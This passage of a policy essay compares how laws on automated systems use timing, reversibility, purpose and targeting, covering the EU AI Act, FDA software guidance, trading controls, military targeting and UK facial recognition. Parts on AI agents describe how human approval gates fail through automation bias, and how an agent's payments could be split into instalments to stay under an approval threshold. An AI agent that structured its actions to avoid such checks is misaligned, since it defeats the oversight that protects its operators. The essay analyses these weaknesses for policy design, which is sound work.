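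The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The Act mentions this risk particularly for systems that give people recommendations, so it does not treat advice as safe just because a person makes the final decision.

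Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to overcome it. IMDA advises companies to track how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take, because very quick approvals or very few rejections can mean that nobody is really checking. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous, since a good system also gives reviewers little to reject. A company could learn more by occasionally inserting a harmless fake error, as in the Claude Code experiment, and counting how many reviewers notice.

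A developer generally cannot escape the high-risk rules by putting a person in charge of the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. The Act does exempt some systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that only prepare material for it, but it never exempts a listed system that profiles people.

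### What governments use instead of timing

The main official texts on agents from 2025 and 2026 base their rules mostly on what the action is, whether it is reversible and who authorised it. None of them makes the rules depend on whether an agent acts immediately or later.

IMDA's framework comes closest to a rule about time. It warns that agents act so quickly that oversight may not stop an unauthorised action before it causes harm. Its main remedy, which does not depend on speed, is for companies to require human approval for unusual behaviour and for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making payments. Companies should also block an action by default if the approver is unreachable. The framework is voluntary and lets companies decide how much risk to accept. For example, a company might require approval only for payments above a certain amount.

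Dayos, one company in the framework, uses the same agent to act on some internal IT requests and advise on others. It sorts requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

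Singapore's AI safety institute also lists "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing agents, in a companion report to its 2026 research agenda (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). Being able to stop an agent makes it safer, but a stop button would not have prevented the loss of the €18,400.

China's approach depends on who has the authority to make a decision. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued guidelines that define agents by their ability to perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, according to China's State Council. The guidelines distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make by itself. A payment could fall into any of these groups, however fast the agent makes it. Users keep the final say, and an agent must not exceed its authorisation,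 according to a summary by China Policy. The guidelines also call for tools that can detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, in Sinocism's translation.

In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act, which he then introduced as a bill. It concerns agents that shop and do similar tasks for consumers. The draft would require an agent to act transparently in its user's best interest and to make clear to websites that it has valid authorisation (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Large platforms would have to let authorised agents in "on the same terms as a user" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so an agent that buys something in a second would have the same access as a person who takes an hour to decide.

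## Rules that depend on how long a person has to decide

Some older rules for automated systems depend on speed, unlike the official texts on AI agents. Regulators of medical software, share trading and weapons treat speed as evidence of whether anyone has a real chance to review or stop what a machine does. If a person would have too little time, the rules usually require someone to do the checks in advance.

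### Medicine: advice that a doctor has no time to check

In the United States, software that advises doctors can count as a medical device, like a pacemaker. Its maker then usually has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
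2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, lab results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

None of the criteria mentions time. The FDA added it as a consideration in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). Under that guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its advice. The guidance also cites automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations.

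Some hospital software sounds an alarm when it finds signs of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, in a patient's record. The doctor has to decide quickly whether to start treatment and can't stop to study how the software weighed dozens of measurements. The FDA treats this software as a device. Software that lists cholesterol drugs for a patient at a routine check-up can be exempt, because the doctor has time to read the guideline behind the list.

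The FDA asks the maker of the sepsis alarm to show in advance that the alarm works, since the doctor can't check it at the bedside. It does not ban the alarm or slow it down, either of which could kill patients.

In the 2022 guidance, the FDA also said that time-critical software failed the third criterion, reasoning that an urgent alarm directs a doctor instead of supporting one. Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, objected that this addition ran against the purpose of the Cures Act (McCarty, 2022, *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*). The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026.

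| | 2022 guidance | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Software for time-critical decisions | A device | Still a device |
| Main reason | It directs the doctor, who also has no time to review its basis | The doctor has no time to review its basis |
| Software that gives one recommendation instead of a list | A device | The FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
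| Software that gives a risk score | A device | The FDA will not enforce the rules for some scores, such as certain predictions of future heart problems |

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a commentary by two lawyers (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), concludes that the change makes no practical difference to time-critical software. The change does make the FDA's reasoning clearer, because urgency now matters mainly as an obstacle to review. The National Law Review reported that the January text still tied time-critical software to the third criterion in at least one place, perhaps by oversight, and the FDA issued a correction later that month. The revised examples still describe urgent alarms as failing both criteria.

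"Time-critical" is as vague a term as "significant delay" in the AI Act. The National Law Review pointed out that the 2022 guidance did not define it. In the 2026 version, a score that predicts heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts can escape enforcement, but a score that predicts them within the next 24 hours cannot. Gonzalez and Newberger note that nobody knows where the line falls between these two. A company whose model predicts problems within a day could perhaps relabel the output as a risk over the next month, although a doctor might respond to a high score in the same way.

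The evidence behind the rule is also thin. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that doctors routinely make urgent decisions and that the FDA cites only one paper on automation bias. That paper is from a 2004 aerospace conference. The FDA's premise is still plausible. Tight time limits also made people worse at comparing faces, and a doctor's skill at making quick decisions about patients doesn't help much with judging an unfamiliar algorithm quickly.

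A more serious weakness is that the guidance takes account of how urgent the decision is but not how busy the doctor is. Software that warns of drug interactions can be exempt, on the assumption that a doctor can look up the source of each warning. But a doctor with 30 patients to see that day has only a few seconds for each decision, even when it isn't urgent, and might dismiss most of the warnings unread.

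The FDA also considers how often a machine measures the patient. It treats a single blood sugar result from a laboratory as medical information but readings from a continuous monitor as a "pattern", and software that analyses a pattern fails the first criterion. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. Its examples count hourly heart rate measurements as a pattern, while its 2026 text generally does not count routine vital signs from separate appointments as one. Software that analyses a pattern can therefore be a device even if the doctor has a week to consider its output.

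### Trading: limits that act before anyone can

In algorithmic trading, software decides when to place an order, at what price and for how many shares. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out how investment firms must control it. The regulation combines controls that work at different speeds:

- **Before an order leaves the firm**, automatic limits block it if it is too large or its price is too far from the market's. A separate limit disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on.
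- **During trading**, the firm monitors its algorithms and must generate an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. It then has to act as soon as possible.
- **In an emergency**, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".
- **Afterwards**, the firm checks its exposure to losses and searches its records for signs of market manipulation. Those alerts can wait until the next trading day.

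The combination exists, according to a recital, because different risks need different controls. Manipulation often shows up only as a pattern across many orders, for example when a trader repeatedly places large orders and cancels them to move the price. A regulator can fine that trader a year later, but a runaway algorithm can bankrupt its owner within hours, so the owner needs to stop it while it is running.

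Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, came close to bankruptcy this way on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server did not track whether a customer's order had already been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

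Knight had a system for monitoring its positions, but it showed trades only after they had happened and produced no automatic alerts, so employees had to notice problems themselves. Before the market opened, another system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. When employees tried to fix the fault during trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which increased the losses.

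Averaged over the 45 minutes, Knight lost about $170,000 a second. The real losses were less even than this, but the average gives an idea of what each control would have been worth:

| Control | Time before it takes effect | Approximate loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on repeated executions | Under a second | Under $170,000 |
| Alert, if someone could stop the system at once | 5 seconds | $850,000 |
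| Alert, if staff need ten minutes to find the cause | 10 minutes | $100 million |
| Review the next morning | After trading ends | $460 million |

A review the next morning could have explained the whole failure but not recovered the money. The exchange cancelled trades in only a handful of stocks, and Knight needed a $400 million rescue within a week. The kill function would not have reversed completed trades either. It would have helped only if staff had also stopped the server from sending new orders, and they didn't know which server was responsible. The EU regulation addresses this problem in its recitals, under which a firm should always be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is behind an order.

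Knight should already have had limits that applied before each trade. A 2010 SEC rule required them, and in 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. The case therefore supports the need for such limits more than it shows that regulators can make firms install them properly.

Rules for automated systems rarely set a time limit as precise as the five-second deadline for alerts. According to the recitals to a companion regulation for trading venues, on EUR-Lex, alerts should come as close to instantly as is technically possible, because they are not effective otherwise. The limit is easy to check from time stamps. But it covers only the alert, so a firm can meet it and still take ten minutes to respond.

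A mistake at Citigroup in London shows what can happen when the limits rely too much on a person. In May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Citi's controls blocked part of it, but $189 billion went through to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators, who enforce similar rules, found that the trader had been able to dismiss a list of warnings without scrolling through all of it, and that the firm's real-time monitoring was too slow to escalate its alerts. They fined Citi a total of £61.6 million.

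The trader had no five-second deadline when the warnings appeared and could have read every one. A hard limit on the order's size would have worked whether or not anybody read the warnings. Such a limit does occasionally block a large order that a client really wants. Firms also choose their own limits, and a firm that wants to avoid blocking these orders can set its limits too high to be useful.

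### Weapons: an exception for attacks that leave no time

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. Its 2023 version requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them.

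One exemption from that review covers human-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks", such as a volley of missiles. The targets must be objects, not people. If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds, a sailor who has to approve each shot may do so too late.

A shortage of time therefore brings medical software under FDA review but exempts some weapons from Pentagon review. The Pentagon's exemption is defensible because it is narrow, and because waiting for a person could kill everyone on the ship. But weapons that act too fast for their operators are also among those that most need testing beforehand. Limiting a weapon to objects does not protect people if it misidentifies the object they are in. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming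 missile. The battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen on the jet.

International rules are much less advanced. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, countries at a UN-backed conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably.

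Diplomats already have a draft from the UN's group of experts. The December 2025 version, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), would prohibit using autonomous weapons against civilians and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A later draft, discussed in a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026), would also ban weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It would require weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

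"Context-appropriate" is a standard, so it can fit both a ship under attack and a city full of civilians. But it gives a commander no figure for how long a person needs to decide, and lawyers may judge that only after a strike.

The draft also leaves out a large part of military AI. According to ThePrint, the draft's requirement of human control is aimed at systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. Software that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders the strike, falls outside that description no matter how quickly the officer decides.

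### Eighty-six seconds per target

The best-known software of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. It combines intelligence and helps staff identify and assess targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) gives the same figure for American forces, citing the Washington Post. The number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month.

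If one team had handled 1,000 targets one after another for the whole day, without a break, it would have had

*86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets = 86.4 seconds per target*

At the average rate for the first month, the figure would be about 200 seconds. But an army does not use one team, and the time available grows in proportion to the number of teams working in parallel:

| Teams working in parallel | Targets per team | Time per target |
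|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 100 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 20 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 100 | 10 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

These times assume that every team works around the clock. If each team works 12 hours a day, its time per target halves. Adding teams also does not help at any stage that one person has to complete. A single commander who had to approve every strike would still have at most 86 seconds for each, even if 100 teams had spent hours preparing them.

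The calculation also counts strikes rather than decisions. Planners can prepare targets months before a war, and some of the 1,000 may have had long and careful reviews. The figure of 86 seconds therefore does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target, but it is a reason to ask how many people checked the targets and when.

Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed, but that the people using it may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, thought that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. A commander who measures progress by the number of targets struck has little reason to give reviewers more time.

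### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). More than 120 of the dead were reportedly children. By late September, the US military had not officially accepted responsibility, although the admiral commanding its forces in the region had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

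People disagree about how far Maven contributed to the strike. Bloomberg reported that the software recommended the site as a target. Its sources included officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises these findings in the newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* and adds that the military used AI for work that had once taken human analysts hours. The newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration.

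Pentagon officials reply that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide whether to strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, explains that American military databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and that Maven could not correct them. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

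These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A person may well have approved the strike, but that does not show that the person had the time or information to question the recommendation. The database may have been wrong before Maven used it, and analysts may also have trusted the output too much. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much each failure mattered. Many of the published details come from Bloomberg, so their appearance in several outlets is not independent confirmation. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published the results as of late October.

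More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at new information. A reviewer who spent an hour rereading the same database entry would have become more confident that the school was a military site, but might have seen the mistake in a minute with a recent satellite image. The photo line-up that Detroit police held after a false face match also added no new information.

The military's later changes mostly concern information. According to The Yeshiva World, it added more public sources on civilian activity to the targeting process and tightened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. Using the software to check its own inputs makes sense, since it can examine every target faster than people can. But some defence officials and outside experts still worry about errors from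 old data, and a check that relies on the same databases may repeat the mistakes in them.

There is little public evidence on whether AI targeting makes strikes safer overall. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased when the US military introduced early versions of the technology in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing does not prove that the software caused the increase, because the military may also have changed where and how often it attacked.

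### What speed can and cannot prove

In all three fields, speed matters because it indicates whether a person can step in. Very little time is strong evidence that they can't, since even a skilled and careful person cannot review the basis for a sepsis alarm in ten seconds or stop a trade that finished a millisecond ago. A regulator can usually tell from a system's design, before any accident, that it leaves too little time.

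Having plenty of time is much weaker evidence that a person will review a system's output carefully, as the testers who approved a coding agent's dangerous commands and the banks that followed SCHUFA's scores show. Regulators therefore have a better reason to add safeguards when decisions are fast than to remove them when decisions are slow. The FDA's exemption is weak on this point because it relies on an expectation that doctors will have enough time and does not require anyone to check whether they use it.

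None of the three sets of rules limits how many decisions one person may handle, although a hospital, bank or army could work out the time per decision from its own records.

The AI Act's line for facial recognition depends mainly on the delay between capturing an image and matching it, whereas these rules concern the time before somebody acts on the output. The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose a system picked out a building from satellite images several years old and an officer ordered a strike 86 seconds later. The Act does not cover military uses, but by its measure this would be retrospective analysis, which gets lighter rules.

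## Other places to draw the line

Lawmakers could sort uses of AI by whom a system searches, why, how far back its data goes, or whether anyone can undo what it does. Each criterion covers harms that a timing rule misses, but none produces sensible results in every case. Britain is choosing among them as its government prepares a law on police facial recognition.

### Treating live and retrospective use alike

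The simplest alternative is to apply one rule to both real-time and retrospective use. That rule could be a ban, which EDRi and the EU's privacy regulators want for public places, or a requirement to get permission before each search. Montana and Utah require warrants for most police use, according to ID Tech Wire's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025).

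Police can't escape such a rule by waiting. But a ban would stop them from identifying a violent attacker from one clear frame, and a permission rule would take up a lot of judges' time. British police ran about 291,000 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026. If a judge spent ten minutes on each, the total would be 48,500 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 30 judges. Britain could afford this. The greater risk is that judges who see thousands of similar requests would start approving them without reading them, as the testers did with a coding agent's commands.

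Some American states restrict one source of images instead. Under a 2017 Oregon law, police agencies that use body-worn cameras must have a policy against running face matching on the recordings, and New Hampshire has a similar law, according to the Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition*. These laws limit retrospective use without using delay as a criterion. They are easy to apply because they depend on whether a recording came from an officer's camera, but they don't cover a doorbell video of the same street.

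### Whom police look for, and why

CDT Europe distinguishes targeted searches from untargeted scans, which explains why people worry more about a camera scanning everyone in a station than about a detective trying to identify someone from a single image. But the two categories overlap when police trace one suspect through footage of a crowd, because they have to scan everyone in the footage to find that person.

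Legislators could instead draw the line according to how many people with no link to the investigation have their faces processed. A live scan of 20,000 passengers and a search of 20,000 recorded faces would then get the same treatment. But legislators would have to decide whether to count the people in the reference database. If they did, a search of one frame against 19 million custody images would appear less targeted than either.

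A rule based on purpose limits what police may search for, usually to serious offences. The AI Act does this for live searches with its list of 16 types of crime. An officer can check a list before a search, although early in an investigation it may be unclear whether a theft was an armed robbery. A rule of this kind doesn't limit the size of a search. Police looking for a murderer could scan a whole city and still comply.

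### How long the data lasts

The EU's Court of Justice limited how much phone data governments can make companies store, and legislators could do the same for video and photographs. British law already limits how long police may keep DNA and fingerprints, and the limit depends partly on whether they arrested the person for a "qualifying offence", such as a violent or sexual crime or burglary. The Home Office acknowledges that the rules on facial images leave police more discretion.

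An inspector can check a storage limit by finding the oldest file. The main drawback is the loss of evidence, including video that could clear a suspect. A limit on camera footage also does not cover reference photographs. The British government keeps passport photographs for 80 years, and Home Office staff can already search them for police in cases involving serious crime, national security or protection of life.

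### What nobody can undo

For AI agents, Singapore's framework and Partnership on AI both look at how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it. Legislators need both criteria. A €4 payment may be irreversible, but nobody needs to approve it. A rough test is that a check is worth making if

*amount at risk × chance of error × share nobody could recover > cost of the check*

Suppose 1% of payments to new accounts are mistaken or fraudulent, the money never comes back, and a phone call to the supplier costs €5 of a clerk's time. The call is then worthwhile for any payment above €500.

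A fixed threshold is easy to get around. An agent could pay the fraudulent invoice of €18,400 in 40 instalments of €460 and never trigger a call. The company can prevent this by adding up all payments to the same new account, but the rule then has to cover a series of actions, which takes more record-keeping.

### The consultation in Britain

The Home Office's December 2025 consultation covered all three kinds of facial recognition search. By then, ten police forces in England and Wales had used live systems, and two were using the phone app.

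The Home Office proposed to weigh the intrusion against the harm police want to prevent. The intrusion would depend partly on whether the place is public or private, whether the person is the subject of an investigation, who sees the results, and whether police want to locate people, identify them or infer something about them. If someone's life were in imminent danger, almost any kind of search might be justified. For less serious harm, police would need a stronger justification and perhaps permission from someone more senior or independent.

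That list of factors omits delay, but the Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025), published the same day, includes "real time or retrospective usage" among the circumstances that the new law would cover. The consultation also considers urgency, which can loosen the controls on live use, whereas the AI Act's line makes them stricter. Under current police guidance, a superintendent must normally authorise a live deployment, but an inspector may do so in an emergency.

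The Home Office's survey of public attitudes supports putting more weight on the offence than on timing. Respondents chose the offences for which they would accept each use:

| Offence | Retrospective use acceptable | Live use acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 91% | 89% |
| Violent crime causing injury | 88% | 84% |
| Burglary, theft or robbery | 83% | 76% |
| Drug offences | 69% | 67% |
| Antisocial behaviour | 61% | 56% |

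For each of the 12 offences in the survey, retrospective use was only two to seven points more acceptable than live use. The gap in acceptability between murder and antisocial behaviour was 30 points for retrospective use and 33 for live use.

The phone app had the least support when the survey asked about each kind of search in general. It was always or usually acceptable to 50% of respondents, compared with 59% for live use to find suspects and 66% for live use to find vulnerable people. The app searches one face at a time, so respondents were evidently not judging by the number of people scanned. They may have disliked the idea of an officer confronting them with a camera.

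### What the respondents wanted

JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, argued for regulating tools by their purpose and function. Its framework would cover any tool that identifies, matches, monitors or profiles people for law enforcement, including when a council or a shop uses it for that purpose. It would cover software that tracks a person through a city by their red coat, which the AI Act's rules on identification may not cover. The tools could be used only to prevent or detect serious harm, and police would need reasonable suspicion tied to the particular deployment.

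JUSTICE still treats live use as special. It wants the riskiest deployments to need independent permission in advance, and gives live biometrics as its example. It would also allow searches of passport, immigration and driving licence photographs only as a last resort and with independent permission, because such searches create a risk of mass retrospective surveillance.

The proposal from Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, is closest to the EU's approach. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes a ban on live use, with exceptions where the need is serious and the use is independently authorised. It cites the *Glukhin* judgment's higher standard for live use. But Liberty also wants strong safeguards for retrospective searches and the phone app, and would extend the law to tools that track cars by their number plates.

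A rule for live cameras alone would miss a lot, as one of Liberty's examples shows. In September 2025, the west London council of Hammersmith and Fulham announced a £3.2 million plan that included live facial recognition cameras and an upgrade to 500 existing cameras so that facial recognition could search their recordings. Police would act on the results, but the council would run the cameras, so a law limited to police forces might not cover either use.

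Privacy International, another campaign group, would prohibit live use, the phone app and any facial recognition at protests. It does not list ordinary retrospective searches among its prohibited uses, so away from protests its line is fairly close to one based on timing. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) emphasises urgency, because both police and private companies had spread the technology without any specific legislation.

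Two other respondents were more concerned with how the law should work. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) asked for a regime that turns principles such as necessity into working rules. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Asress Gikay (2026), a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, favoured a proportionate framework that takes account of context. Gikay would put general rules and key safeguards in an act of Parliament and the details in secondary legislation, which ministers can change more quickly.

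Gikay's approach would make it easier to keep up with new technology, but ministers could use that flexibility to widen the permitted purposes with little debate. Liberty would instead put a short list of purposes in the legislation, which is safer if the main worry is gradual expansion.

### What ministers announced in November 2026

The government published its formal response on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statute with specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a new independent oversight body. The measures would go into a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Home Office had received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, and did not treat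 them as representative of public opinion.

The oversight body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a police force that breaks the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The injunction would come after a breach, whereas JUSTICE and Liberty want someone independent to approve the use of live facial recognition beforehand. The government also promised independent testing for bias, a statutory code of practice for police and a separate code for businesses.

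The most important new limit is that police use must be "intelligence led" and proportionate. The Home Office says police would use the technology only when "officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". This wording makes sense for a street camera but not for a detective searching a database, so the government has in effect proposed a special rule for live use after a consultation that avoided distinguishing it from retrospective use.

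If the British bill requires only that wanted people "could" be present, nearly all of today's deployments would probably pass. Tens of thousands of people pass through a large London station every day, and some of them could always be wanted. The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, require a reason to expect a particular person to be there.

The Home Office's example also fits the rule badly. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or notification requirements. The announcement does not suggest that the other 79 were wanted for anything. Checking on registered offenders may be a good use of police time, but it is a different purpose from finding wanted people, and the bill would have to specify whether it is allowed.

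Policing minister Sarah Jones said the new facial recognition law would set "parameters and principles", as reported in TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism*. She said police should not use the technology over an unpaid parking fine. Few people would disagree, so her example gives little guidance on harder cases.

A harder case came up the next day, when IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the Home Office was considering live facial recognition at transport hubs and public events for immigration enforcement. Unlawful re-entry is not on the AI Act's list of crimes. Under a British proportionality test, officials could argue that it is serious enough, and the public would not know whether they were right until a court ruled. If the statute listed the crimes that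 qualify, Parliament would have to decide beforehand whether to include unlawful re-entry.

In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's response but asked how officials would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a particular use is acceptable. Webster also asked which safeguards would be in the act itself and which only in the code.

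### Six cases

The criteria are easier to compare on specific cases. Suppose that:

- a live camera at a station looks for a mixed list of suspects, from robbers to shoplifters
- police search a year of footage from a city's cameras for one burglary suspect
- Italian police keep the faces of everyone at a stadium for seven days, as the June draft allowed
- an officer photographs someone who refuses to give a name, and an app searches for the face
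- an agent pays the fraudulent invoice for €18,400
- a bank clerk always follows a credit score

A good rule would put a strict safeguard, such as outside permission, a hold on the payment or a real review of the score, on all of these except the phone check. The phone check needs only light rules because it concerns one person, who is present and can correct a mistake. A good rule for agents would also let routine payments go through.

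In the table, "permission" means that somebody outside the system must approve every use, and "targeting" means stricter rules for collecting or searching the data of people nobody suspects. "Too little" includes cases that a criterion doesn't cover at all.

| Case | Timing | Permission | Targeting | Purpose and seriousness | Retention and look-back | Reversibility and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
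| Live watchlist at a station | Right | Right | Right | Right | Too little | Hard to apply |
| A year of footage, one face | Too little | Right | Hard to apply | Right | Right | Hard to apply |
| Italy's seven-day store | Too little | Hard to apply | Right | Hard to apply | Too little | Hard to apply |
| Street check by phone | Too much | Too much | Right | Too much | Right | Right |
| Agent making a payment | Hard to apply | Too much | Too little | Too little | Too little | Right |
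| Score a clerk always accepts | Too little | Too little | Too little | Right | Too little | Right |

Several of these marks are open to argument.

**The street check.** Privacy International would ban the app. People in England and Wales can usually refuse to give police their name, and anyone who thinks police should respect that refusal would agree with the three "too much" marks and find the other three too lenient. The strongest reply is that the app can also identify someone who is unconscious. A rule could allow that use and still protect people who choose to stay silent, but it would have to consider purpose as well as targeting.

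A rule based on purpose would stop police from searching a year of footage for a burglary suspect, but only because burglary is not on the AI Act's list. If the man were suspected of murder, the rule would let police reconstruct a year of his life and check every face that passed the cameras. A limit on how far back police can search works for both suspects. Police might reasonably want a longer limit for murder, and British law takes that approach to DNA.

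Police collect the faces in the seven-day store before any crime occurs, so there is no offence to assess and no search for a judge to approve. Tests based on permission or the seriousness of the offence would work only if the law also applied them to the collection. A targeting test is easier to use here because the data plainly belongs to people nobody suspects. A retention limit fails if it is the same as for ordinary video. It would work if legislators set a separate limit of zero for face templates that match nobody on a watchlist, which is already British Transport Police's practice.

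Reversibility works much better as a criterion for payments than for surveillance, because a bank can say whether the money is recoverable. Some effects of surveillance are temporary, since a police stop ends after a few minutes and police can delete a face template. Others are permanent, as when an officer learns who attended a political meeting or a protester misses a march. The criterion would cover all facial recognition, including the phone check, if legislators counted every disclosure as irreversible, and almost no surveillance if they counted none.

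Whether a timing rule catches the agent's fraudulent payment depends on which interval the rule measures. The AI Act's measure doesn't distinguish the agent from an advisory system. A rule about the time between output and action would catch the payment, but also every routine one. Requiring approval of everything would likewise hold up routine payments, and it would add nothing for the score because the clerk already approves each decision. A rule about reversibility and size can apply to the score only if it treats the refused loan as the score's effect, much as the Court of Justice did in *SCHUFA*.

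No single criterion in the table gives the right result in all six cases. But targeting, retention and reversibility never impose strict rules where they aren't needed, and at least one of the three gives the right result in every case. A law that applied strict rules whenever any of the three required them would therefore get all six cases right without using timing, provided that courts could settle the cells marked "hard to apply".

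### The case for keeping timing

These six cases are unusually hard for a timing rule, and most police searches are simpler. A timing rule sensibly places stricter limits on a van that scans a shopping street than on a detective who searches one frame from a crime scene. A rule based on seriousness or the number of bystanders requires more judgement, and officers who want to run a search will tend to judge in their own favour.

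A regulator using the other criteria could also easily underrate the harm of keeping a known protester away from a demonstration. The Moscow police were looking for a particular person and didn't need a long archive, and officials could have described the purpose as preventing disorder. A government that wants to suppress protest can stretch the meaning of "serious threat" more easily than it can claim that a live camera feed is an old recording.

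Perhaps the best reason to keep the distinction between real-time and retrospective use is that it helps decide when someone must check a search. Permission for a live scan has to come first, because a judge who refuses it afterwards can't undo the scan or the stops that followed. With a recording, police can usually preserve the video, ask a judge and search it the next day, unless someone is in danger. On this reasoning, the AI Act is too lenient in letting police routinely search recordings first and ask for permission afterwards.

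Used this way, timing adds a safeguard to live searches without taking any away from retrospective ones. Parliament could require independent permission for every live deployment, and for any search of recordings that covers more than a set number of days or bystanders. Using the station camera would need permission because it is live, and searching the year of footage would need it because of the footage's length. Police would still have to justify searching the detective's single frame under the ordinary rules on necessity, but would not need a judge's permission.
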